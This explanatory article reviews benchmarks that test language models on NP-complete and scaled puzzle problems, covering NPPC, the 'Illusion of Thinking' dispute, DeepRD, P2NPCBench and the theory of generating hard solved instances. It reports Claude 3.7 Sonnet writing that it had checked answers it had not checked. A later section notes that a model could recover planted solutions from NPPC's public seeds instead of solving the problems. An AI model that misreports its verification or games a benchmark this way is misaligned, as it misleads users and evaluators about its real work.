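- **Assumptions and guesses.** In one superstring problem, the model settled on a string of length 20 while admitting that it might lack some of the required parts. It explained that it had already spent a long time and would make "an educated guess".
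- **Slips in manual work, and avoidance of it.** The model miscounted long lists. On a graph of 40 nodes, it recognised that it should check each edge, decided this would take too long, and looked for a shortcut.
- **Reliance on the example.** It took the 20 nodes that solved the example in the prompt and tried to adapt them to a new graph with different edges.
- **Repetition.** It noted again and again that node 8 touched many edges, without getting any further.

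Some of these failures are partly due to the test's design. Yang and colleagues criticise the model for calculating by hand instead of programming, but it had no way to run a program. It could rely on a solved example only because the prompt contained one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed attempts were shorter. It would outline a sensible method, skip the detailed calculation, and then write that it had checked the answer. In one vertex cover attempt, it listed nodes that touched many edges and wrote that they covered the whole graph.

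The two smaller models had a limit of 7,500 tokens per response, and QwQ-32B reached it in 64.53% of cases, often before giving any answer. Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 32,768 tokens for QwQ-32B and found no significant improvement in its overall success rate, although DeepSeek-R1 had needed more than 7,500 tokens for many of its correct 3SAT answers. On some hard problems, QwQ-32B repeated its final answer until it reached the limit. On others it guessed, and in one such case it wrote that an exact answer would require a SAT solver.

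### Cost and later models

Evaluating each model priced in dollars cost between $10.31 and $522.48, or about 0.1 to 5 cents per instance over 10,800 instances. Yang and colleagues put the cost of one evaluation on ChatbotArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, at about $3,000.

All ten models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The 2026 journal version has results for the same ten. In it, Yang and colleagues promise to add o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, GPT-5 and several others in the next update. They also keep a leaderboard with the code on GitHub. *NP-Engine* (2025), a project that uses generated NP-hard problems to improve models' reasoning, mentions NPPC only as earlier work on evaluation.

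Other tests of NP-complete problems cover newer models, though their scales differ from NPPC's. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models began to fail on logic formulas at level 3, while GPT-5 Pro made no errors up to level 6. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) tested twelve models on NP-complete problems paired with problems in P. All twelve did worse on the NP-complete problems, averaging 35.4% on those and 63.8% on the problems in P. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% of the NP-complete problems and 94.4% of those in P, so the NP-complete half leaves the best models more room to improve. On SAT and clique, however, the open models Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and had the top scores.

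## Scaling over complexity: what makes a larger problem a harder one

NPPC sets its levels by problem size, such as the number of variables, nodes or cities. Raising such a difficulty parameter always makes a problem larger, but whether it makes the problem harder depends on what else changes with size. The work may get longer, with more steps to get right even for someone who already knows the method. The search may also grow, with more possibilities to go through before one works. The parameter can also change the problem's structure, meaning how tightly the rules constrain a solution and whether they allow a shortcut.

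A model's score may fall because a problem is longer, requires more search, or starts from different information, and the drop alone does not show which. Copying out a telephone directory takes a long time but requires no search. Adding a fifth ten-digit dial to a combination lock multiplies the number of possible combinations by ten, though the answer is only one digit longer. Two Sudokus on the same 9×9 grid can differ greatly in difficulty depending on which digits the setter has filled in.

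### Longer work

Suppose a solution takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

p^L

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* applies this formula to several puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, n discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length. The method is the same for any number of discs, and anyone who knows it never has to search.

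| Discs | Moves | Success if p = 0.999 | Success if p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | 3.8% |

A model that makes ten times fewer errors can handle a solution ten times as long, but in Tower of Hanoi that adds only about 3.3 discs. The same improvement adds many more levels in Checker Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers on a single line must swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Raising the per-move accuracy p from 0.999 to 0.9999 moves the point of 50% success from about 25 checkers of each colour to about 82.

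The choice of parameter therefore affects how sudden a failure looks. *Empirical Evidence* starts from the hypothesis that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as problems grow, while one that relies on pattern matching should fail abruptly. Tower of Hanoi cannot test this when results are plotted against the number of discs, because even a solver with a constant error rate of one in a thousand moves would see its chance of solving the puzzle drop from 77% to under 2% between 8 and 12 discs.

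The formula is crude, since a model may notice and fix a mistake, and p may change as problems grow. On NPPC's 3SAT problems, for example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% with 30 clauses and 13% with 80. If each clause counts as a step, these scores correspond to a p of about 0.999 at the smaller size and 0.975 at the larger. Had p stayed at 0.999, the model would have scored about 92% with 80 clauses.

### Larger searches and tighter constraints

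In 3SAT, n variables allow 2ⁿ assignments, but the difficulty of finding a solution also depends on how many of them work. A random clause on three different variables rules out one assignment in eight, so a random formula with m clauses has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m

satisfying assignments. At NPPC's top level, where n and m are both 80, this gives about 3 × 10¹⁹. That is one assignment in about 44,000, so a program that did nothing but guess would usually succeed within a second.

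An ordinary solving program does not need to guess. With one clause per variable, each variable appears in three clauses on average, and about 28 of the 80 variables appear only unnegated or only negated. The program can set each of these to the value that makes its clauses true, then delete those clauses. This leaves other variables in only one form, so the program repeats the step. At this ratio, repeating the step nearly always clears the whole formula.

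Raising the number of clauses to 342 while keeping the 80 variables reduces the average number of solutions to about 18,000, or one assignment in 7 × 10¹⁹. The formula then has about 4.27 clauses per variable, close to the 4.26 at which *Empirical Evidence* puts the peak of difficulty for random 3SAT. Random formulas go from almost always having a solution well below that ratio to almost never having one well above it. This change, which researchers call a phase transition by analogy with water freezing, becomes sharper as the number of variables grows.

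Search is hardest near the transition. Far below it, there are so many solutions that most early choices can lead to one. Far above it, a wrong choice soon produces a contradiction, which lets a solver abandon whole branches. In between, a solver can set dozens of variables before a contradiction shows that an early choice was wrong.

The average number of solutions is a slightly misleading guide to the transition, because it does not fall to one until about 5.19 clauses per variable. Between the transition and that ratio, most formulas have no solution, but a few have so many that they keep the average up. These figures are for random formulas without a planted solution. NPPC guarantees that every formula has a solution, and building random clauses around a randomly chosen solution favours formulas with many solutions, so its average at the top level is probably even higher.

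NPPC's 3SAT levels increase variables and clauses together, so they never come near the hard ratio of clauses to variables. Higher levels give the model a longer formula to keep track of and more possible assignments, but solutions remain easy to find. The low scores at level 10 show that the models of early 2025 lost track of a long list of conditions, but they are poor evidence that the models had met the kind of difficulty 3SAT is famous for.

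The theory of NP-completeness does not rule out such easy levels. It concerns the worst case, whereas a benchmark draws its instances from a particular generator. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the theory, treat a problem and the distribution of its instances as a pair, because the same problem may be easy under one distribution and hard under another. They follow a definition by Leonid Levin, in which an algorithm is efficient on average if, for some constant c > 0,

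Pr(running time > T) ≤ poly(n) / T^c

where poly(n) is some polynomial in the size of the instance. The algorithm may take very long on some instances, as long as these are correspondingly rare. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a major open question whether P ≠ NP would imply that any problem in NP is hard on average in this sense. So even a proof that P differs from NP would not guarantee that a given generator produces hard instances. Its designers have to check by running good solving programs on the output.

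### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument in 2025 centred on the difference between length and other kinds of difficulty. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six Apple researchers, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, collapsed to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the paper, and some critics of AI took the result as proof that the models do not reason at all.

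Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which allowed the researchers to compare models that reason at length with closely related models that don't. They added OpenAI's o3-mini for the accuracy tests. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and, apart from o3-mini, a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

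On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead at medium sizes, and at large sizes both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. In Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves to solve. In River Crossing, it collapsed mostly at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

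Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible.

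Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the solution with 12 discs but not with 13. Some models stopped early and explained that they wanted "to avoid making this too long". In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The recursive program is in many textbooks, so this result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could work one out.

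Another objection was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding a nearly shortest sequence takes linear time, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. A model that followed its instructions was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one it was scored on.

Apple's researchers responded by revising their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi above 12 discs and River Crossing from six pairs up. They wrote that River Crossing's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem, because those puzzles cannot be solved. They were right, however, that most of the result still holds after the correction, because the models had already failed at three pairs in River Crossing and eight discs in Tower of Hanoi, far below any limit on output. In Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, the models typically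 made their first wrong move within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves.

An early first error is good evidence that the output limit did not cause the failure. The formula p^L also predicts early errors, since a model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will make its first mistake after about a hundred moves, however many remain. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to a p of about 0.993. With the same p, it would solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles, so a score of zero in 25 attempts would be unsurprising. To reach 50% at 15 discs, the model would have to make about 300 times fewer errors per move.

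Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that random sampling of tokens causes the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. But a model's most likely token can also be wrong, so this test does not rule out the p^L explanation. Temperature zero also changed the result in Blocks World, where R1 collapsed at four blocks. With random sampling, it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

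A constant p does not explain everything either. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, but with 12 it sometimes went wrong before move 50. It also solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and therefore in training data. Lawsen points instead to the number of choices at each step. A player who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi never has to choose, while other puzzles require looking ahead. The explanations are compatible, because a model that has seen a method often enough in training no longer needs to search.

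Shojaee and colleagues' most surprising claim was that putting an algorithm in the prompt did not help. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For Tower of Hanoi, this fits a failure of reliability, since giving a model a method it already knows does not make it more accurate at move 100. For Checker Jumping, the test was weaker than it sounds because the algorithm tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

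### A hundred pairs, or five

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. To remove the output limit in Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. This rules out the output limit as the main cause of failure at that size, although errors could still accumulate because the full solution was just as long.

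In another test, two copies of the model took turns, with a shared record of the moves. This setup did worse and ran into trouble starting at four discs. The copies mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth between the same positions without getting closer to the goal. Perfect accuracy on single moves would not have helped, because the copies had no plan.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. A boat that holds four people can take any number of pairs across, but a boat that holds two can take at most three pairs, and one that holds three can take at most five. With the four-person boat, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, in up to 200 crossings. With the three-person boat, it struggled at four pairs and did worst at five.

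In the easy case, where the boat holds four, repeating one pattern solves the puzzle without search. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Actors always stay with their agents, so no one can break the safety rule. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so pairs must split up, and with five pairs very few sequences of crossings are safe. Removing one seat matters far more than adding people because it changes the structure of the solution, whereas adding people mostly makes the solution longer.

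Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the hard cases to the phase transition in 3SAT, since five pairs is the most that a three-person boat can get across. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because three pairs is the most for a two-person boat, yet they count that boat among the easy settings, perhaps because that version is a classic puzzle with many published solutions. They also say the three-person boat has more solutions above five pairs, although by their own rule it has none. Ten trials per setting also leave a good deal of room for chance, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

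Even so, the finding complicates the design of difficulty levels. If a generator used the number of pairs as its difficulty parameter and chose a boat large enough to make each puzzle solvable, its level for 100 pairs would be much easier than its level for five. Designers have to test several models to see whether accuracy falls from one level to the next, because one model may fail a puzzle that another has memorized.

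### Large graphs with short paths

The NLGraph benchmark contains an even simpler case of large problems that are not hard. In one of its tasks, a model gets a list of links between numbered nodes and must say whether a path joins two of them. The hardest category has the largest graphs, yet *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99% of it and DeepSeek-R1 96%, even though the models had to give the full path instead of a "yes" or "no".

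The graphs in that category are random, with at least 26 nodes and a link between any two of them with probability q of at least 0.3. In such a graph with N nodes, the average distance between two nodes is about

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(qN) + 1/2

For 26 nodes and q = 0.3, this comes to 1.8 steps. It falls to 1.6 for 1,000 nodes because the number of links grows faster than the number of nodes. A larger graph gives the model more text to read but a slightly shorter path to find.

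Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), whose generator controls two other parameters, the number of branches (links out of the starting node) and the lookahead (the number of rounds of search needed to tell which branch is right). For example, a model might have to get from node 5 to node 6 using the one-way links 5→4, 5→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3. The first round of search finds nodes 4 and 3, but doesn't show which of them leads to 6. The second round finds that 3 does, so the lookahead is 2.

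The test set had ten graphs for each combination of branch count, from 2 to 16, and lookahead, from 2 to 800. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but their accuracy fell steeply at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. OpenAI's larger o3, which was too expensive to run on more than a small part of the set, solved 10% of the graphs with two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and none with more branches. The reasoning models seldom reached their token limits, so the earlier dispute over output length does not apply here.

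DeepRD also includes chains, in which each node has only one way forward. These need no search, and the models did much better on them than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still fell when the chains got long. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links in path order, every model was nearly perfect. The difficulty of a chain lies in repeatedly finding the next link in a long shuffled list without missing one. In 15 of 20 attempts in which R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a link it needed. Search makes the task harder still, but overlooked links account for much of the decline in accuracy.

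The same graphs can be turned into logic problems in ordinary sentences, such as "Everyone that is inesam is imuack", in which the model has to name the next step of a proof. Accuracy on these problems collapsed much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4o appeared to do best on the hardest problems, probably because it guessed more readily than the other models; its answers there were fewer than ten tokens long. When a generator asks for a single step instead of a complete solution, a model can score well above zero by guessing, however hard the problems become.

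Rameshkumar and colleagues checked whether such lookaheads occur in several large collections of real data. In a graph of facts drawn from Wikidata, 99% of the pairs of connected items had a lookahead of about 100 or less. Mathematical proofs were more demanding. Half of the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection had at least 16 lines, and a quarter had at least 32, the range in which the models had begun to fail on the artificial proofs.

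A program takes linear time to find a path or to solve Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid to match the count given for each row and column. In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) gave Tents to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models of the time. None of them solved a grid with more than 100 squares. The number of tokens o3-mini used rose in step with the size of the grid, peaked at about 100 squares and then fell. The other models did not show this fall, so it does not hold for reasoning models in general. For a model working in text alone, then, a problem can become too hard just by getting longer, even if it is not NP-complete.

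### Pairs that differ in one detail

Comparing Tents with 3SAT reveals little about the effect of NP-completeness, because the two problems differ in almost every other way too. P2NPCBench, the benchmark in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026), is designed to isolate that effect. The two problems in each of its 12 pairs share a setting and differ in one structural detail, such as whether a graph must be coloured with two colours or three. With two colours, choosing a colour for one node forces the colours of its neighbours, then of theirs, so a single pass either completes the colouring or reaches a contradiction. A third colour leaves choices open at nearly every node and makes the problem NP-complete.

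The models write a Python program to solve the instances, and it must pass every test for a problem to count as solved. The average was 63.8% on the problems in P and 35.4% on the NP-complete ones, but results differed widely between pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of the two-colour problems and 52.4% of the three-colour ones. In job-shop scheduling, where jobs must pass through several machines, the twelve models averaged 73.6% on the version in P and 28.6% on the NP-complete version. For colouring the edges of a graph instead of its nodes, the averages were 26.7% on the version in P and 24.2% on the NP-complete version. The version in P has a fast method, but it is intricate, and most of the models could not write it.

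Programs for NP-complete problems failed mostly by crashing or giving wrong answers. Crashes caused 44.1% of the failed tests, wrong answers 33.2% and timeouts 22.7%. Many of the crashes came from broken or unfinished code. Raising the time limit from one second to ten improved average accuracy on these problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The extra difficulty of the NP-complete versions thus came more from writing a correct program than from the program's running time.

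The wording of the problems also accounts for part of the gap. One language model rewrote each problem repeatedly, removing textbook phrases and hiding the familiar form in a story, until a panel of four other models failed. Reference programs checked that the answers had not changed. Between the original and final versions, average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the problems in P and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete ones, which narrowed the gap from 24.6 points to 14.5. Some of the apparent effect of NP-completeness therefore came from models recognising the easy problems by their usual descriptions. A designer can also make a test much harder for current models by rewording the problems, without changing their size, their structure or the search they require, although the added difficulty may not last once models have trained on similar stories.

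### How far the point of failure has moved

The models tested in the 2025 experiments have since had several successors. The point at which models fail has moved by different amounts on different problems, and there is no common scale for measuring the change. In River Crossing, the shift was already visible during 2025. The models in Apple's experiment mostly failed once there were three or more pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat and failed mainly at four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

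*Empirical Evidence*, from April 2026, tests six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models include GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the puzzles, accuracy still dropped abruptly beyond some size, as it had in 2025. The drop was often more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent it. A model that improved on one family of puzzles did not necessarily improve on the others, so reporting a single "point of failure" for a model would be misleading.

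P2NPCBench shows how uneven the progress was later in the year. The three proprietary models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Gemini Flash, averaged 91.7% on the problems in P, which leaves little room for improvement, and 62.9% on the NP-complete ones. The nine open models averaged 54.5% on the problems in P and 26.2% on the NP-complete ones. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 75.5% of the problems in P but only 21.2% of the NP-complete ones. That second score was no better than that of Llama-4-Scout, which solved less than half as many of the problems in P. Larger models did not always do better. Google's Gemma-3 solved 7.3% of the NP-complete problems with 4 billion parameters, 26.4% with 12 billion and 25.0% with 27 billion.

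*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) argues that making problems longer is the wrong way to keep up with improving models. It says that very long solutions with a fixed pattern, like those of Tower of Hanoi, test bookkeeping more than reasoning, and that failure at that length is neither surprising nor informative. In ProofGrid, its benchmark, models write, check and repair logical proofs that fit on a few pages, and a program checks each step. The benchmark leaves out Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi and 3SAT because a model could hand these to a standard algorithm.

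Short problems separated models well. On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%, although the three were within four points of each other on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. The strongest of the 24 models now do well on several basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remain unsolved, including some that involve finding a hidden combinatorial structure.

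Arkoudas and Batzoglou are right that a long Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of whether a model can find a method. But they dismiss bookkeeping too quickly. A model that audits a year of accounts or changes a large program has to get thousands of small steps right, and p^L applies to that work as much as to a puzzle. A benchmark can legitimately raise difficulty by adding length, provided its designers say so and don't present the scores as a measure of search.

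## Whether the difficulty can always be raised

Yang and colleagues describe a contest between model training and their benchmark. Training makes models better at reasoning, and the benchmark's operators respond by generating harder problems. If they can always do so, no model will ever use up the benchmark. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Harder instances always exist.
2. A generator can produce them and know that they have solutions.
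3. Models that can run software cannot solve them all.
4. Scores at the harder levels still tell models apart.

If P differs from NP, every NP-complete problem has hard instances. The other three premises need separate support, some of which is missing.

### Hard instances can be hard to find

If P and NP differ, every fast program for 3SAT fails on infinitely many formulas. If a program failed on only a thousand, those answers could be stored in a table, and the program would then solve every formula quickly, which would make P equal to NP. Since there are only finitely many formulas of each size, the program must fail on some formulas larger than any given size. For a language model with a fixed output limit, this is true even if P equals NP, because some solutions are too long for the model to write down.

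This argument doesn't show how to find the hard formulas. *The Challenger-Solver game* (Gurevich, 1989) describes a game in which a Challenger picks instances of an NP problem and a Solver tries to solve them. Even if some instances take exponential time to solve, the Challenger may need exponential time to find one, so the Solver may only face easy instances.

Colouring a graph with three colours is NP-complete, but Gurevich notes that if all graphs with a given number of nodes are equally likely, simple backtracking decides whether three colours are enough in 197 steps on average, however many nodes there are. Large random graphs contain many groups of four nodes that are all joined to one another. Such a group needs four colours, so the program can stop and answer "no" as soon as it finds one. A benchmark that drew its graphs this way could add nodes forever without making the problem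 harder.

NPPC avoids this problem because its graphs always have a valid colouring and are much sparser. At its top level, they have 30 nodes and 80 edges, while a typical random graph with 30 nodes has nearly 220. But the example shows that a designer can't rely on NP-completeness and a size setting alone to raise the difficulty.

### The teacher who wanted to stump Gauss

In a well-known story, a teacher tells a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss answers almost at once. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) invents a sequel in which the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with finding a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to show the class the answer afterwards, so he needs problems with short solutions that are easy to check. The problems in NPPC have to meet the same requirement.

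Whether Grouse can succeed depends on facts about computation that nobody has settled. Impagliazzo sorts the possibilities into five worlds.

| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard | Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
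| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with solutions | Grouse stumps Gauss, but can't solve the problem either |
| Minicrypt | Hard instances are easy to generate together with solutions | Grouse stumps Gauss and then shows the class the answer |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favourite pupil, talking in front of Gauss, choose a problem that only the two of them can solve |

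Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, because nobody had broken the main public-key cryptosystems, but he called the evidence fragile. Nobody has proved which of his five worlds is the real one.

In Heuristica, each increase in an ever-scaling benchmark's difficulty would take its operators an amount of computing comparable to what the models need to solve the new problems. Impagliazzo assumes that Gauss, being a genius, has some advantage over Grouse. A well-funded AI company might have a similar advantage over a university group that maintains a benchmark.

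A weaker benchmark would still be possible in Pessiland. Its operators could publish formulas without knowing whether they have solutions, then check any solution a model submitted. The results would still rank the models, but nobody would know the highest possible score, or whether a formula that every model failed to solve was hard or impossible. The River Crossing puzzles in Apple's experiment caused similar confusion, although the impossibility there was easy to prove. NPPC guarantees that each instance has a solution, so it can produce hard instances without limit only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

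### Invulnerable generators

Making a problem with a known answer can be much easier than solving one. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) points out that a generator only has to know the answers to problems it produced itself, while a solver has to handle problems that come from elsewhere. For example, a computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

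Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990), in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, made the idea precise. Their generator receives a size n and, in polynomial time, produces an instance x of that size and a solution w. An adversary, which can be any polynomial-time program, sees only x and wins if it finds a solution. The adversary's solution doesn't have to be w. It also wins if the generator fails to produce anything. For a number α between 0 and 1, the generator is α-invulnerable if, for every adversary, there are infinitely many sizes n at which

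Pr(the adversary wins) ≤ 1 − α

With α = 0.9, every fast solver would fail on at least 90% of the instances at infinitely many sizes. Those sizes might be far apart or too large to use, and they might differ between solvers. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that a practical designer would want to know which sizes are hard. For a benchmark, the definition therefore guarantees that hard levels exist, but not that a particular level, such as level 10, is hard.

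Invulnerable generators are nearly the same as one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given a one-way function g, a generator can pick a random w, compute x = g(w), and pose the problem of finding any input that g maps to x. The generator already has one solution, w.

Conversely, an invulnerable generator gives a function that is hard to reverse. The generator makes its random choices using a string of random digits, so it defines a function from those digits to the instance x. Anyone who could reverse that function could find a string that produces x, run the generator on it, and read off a solution. Gurevich suggests that a customer leaving valuables at a bank could use such a solved instance, giving the clerk a formula and keeping a satisfying assignment as the password. The clerk could check the password but couldn't work it out from the formula.

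In practice, generators often start from a short seed, which allows a shortcut that the theory doesn't cover. If there are only four billion possible seeds, a program can run the generator on each one until it reproduces the published problem, however hard that problem is to solve directly. NPPC's code is public, and its published settings list the seeds 42, 53 and 64. A model that could download and run the code might recover the planted solutions without solving the problems. Using long, secret seeds would prevent this.

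Abadi and colleagues also proved that a generator with some invulnerability can be the starting point for a much stronger one. Suppose that every fast solver fails on at least a share α of the instances, and that a particular solver cracks at least (1 − α)/2 of them. The designer runs that solver on each new instance and throws away the ones it cracks, which leaves at most (1 + α)/2 of the original supply. Any other fast solver, run together with the first, must still fail on a share α of the original supply, and all of those instances are among the ones the designer kept. The share of hard instances is therefore now at least

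α ÷ (1 + α)/2 = 2α / (1 + α)

Starting from 10%, repeated rounds give 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%. If at any stage no solver can solve enough instances for the next round, the generator is already at least as strong as that round would have made it. A benchmark could copy this method by running good solvers on every instance and keeping only the ones they fail to solve. Each remaining instance would still have a known solution, because the generator planted one. But the filter removes only instances that existing solvers can solve, and a better solver might appear the following year and solve some of the rest.

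They also proved that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then so does SAT, the version of 3SAT that allows clauses of any length. This is encouraging for benchmarks based on logic formulas. If factoring is hard, some generator of SAT formulas produces hard instances with known solutions. Even if factoring turns out to be easy, some other source of hardness may take its place.

### Why P ≠ NP is not known to be enough

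An invulnerable generator can exist only if P differs from NP, because if they were equal, a fast solver would find the solutions. Nobody knows whether P differing from NP is enough to guarantee that such a generator exists. A proof that they differ would rule out Algorithmica, but the real world could still be Heuristica or Pessiland, where no invulnerable generator exists.

Abadi and colleagues showed that a large family of proof methods can't derive the existence of invulnerable generators from P ≠ NP. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step, and many proofs remain valid when every program has access to the same oracle. Abadi and colleagues constructed an oracle with which P still differs from NP but invulnerable generators can't exist. Any proof that P ≠ NP implies invulnerable generators must therefore fail when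 programs have access to this oracle.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a further obstacle. One natural strategy is to show that any solver that succeeds on most instances can be used to build one that succeeds on all of them. Under standard assumptions, this can't work if the new solver treats the old one as a black box and chooses all its questions in advance. It might still work if the new solver chooses each question based on earlier answers or inspects the old solver's code.

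In practice, it is reasonable to assume that one-way functions exist. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that encryption and electronic signatures would be impossible without them. This assumption supports the claim that some generator can produce hard problems with known solutions, but a given benchmark's generator may not, because simple ways of planting a solution can reveal it.

### How a planted solution leaks

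Abadi and colleagues give the example of 3SAT. The obvious generator first randomly assigns true or false to each variable. For each clause, it then picks three variables at random and chooses a version of the clause that the assignment satisfies.

Take a clause on the variables A, B and C, and suppose that all three are true in the planted solution. There are eight ways to decide which of the three to negate. Only "not-A or not-B or not-C" fails, so the generator picks one of the other seven. Four of these contain A and three contain not-A. The same calculation applies whatever the planted values are, so that

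Pr(a clause contains the true form of a variable) / Pr(it contains the false form) = 4/3

A solver can therefore count how often each variable appears with and without "not", and guess the value that makes the more common form true. With n variables, this recovers the whole planted solution with high probability if there are at least k × n ln n clauses, for some constant k.

Counting alone would not solve a formula of the size that benchmarks use. In NPPC's largest 3SAT problems, with 80 variables and 80 clauses, a variable appears three times on average. If NPPC plants its solutions in this way, the majority among three appearances is right about 61% of the time. Near the hard ratio of clauses to variables, a variable appears about 13 times and the majority is right about 70% of the time. Getting all 80 variables right with 99% probability would take about 640 appearances of each, or some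 17,000 clauses. But a guess that gets 70% of the variables right is a much better place to start a search than a random one, and this advantage comes from how the generator plants solutions, not from the 3SAT problem itself.

The obvious repair is to require each clause to have at least one true part and at least one false part. This also rules out "A or B or C" in the example, leaving six versions, three with A and three with not-A. A and not-A are now equally common, but pairs of variables still reveal the solution. The parts containing A and B have the same truth value in only two of the six versions. By counting pairs, a solver can work out which parts tend to have opposite values, and Abadi and colleagues show that this also recovers the solution, with a number of clauses proportional to n² ln n. Designers of SAT generators have since tried other mixtures of clauses and tested them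 by running strong solvers on the output.

The number puzzle used earlier as an example has a different kind of weakness. Adding digits to the numbers without lengthening the list can make the puzzle easier to solve, even though it looks harder. Abadi and colleagues point out that when the numbers are large enough compared with the length of the list, a method by Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko almost always finds a solution. The total then contains so much information that hardly any other selection of numbers could match it.

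### What a generator can never produce

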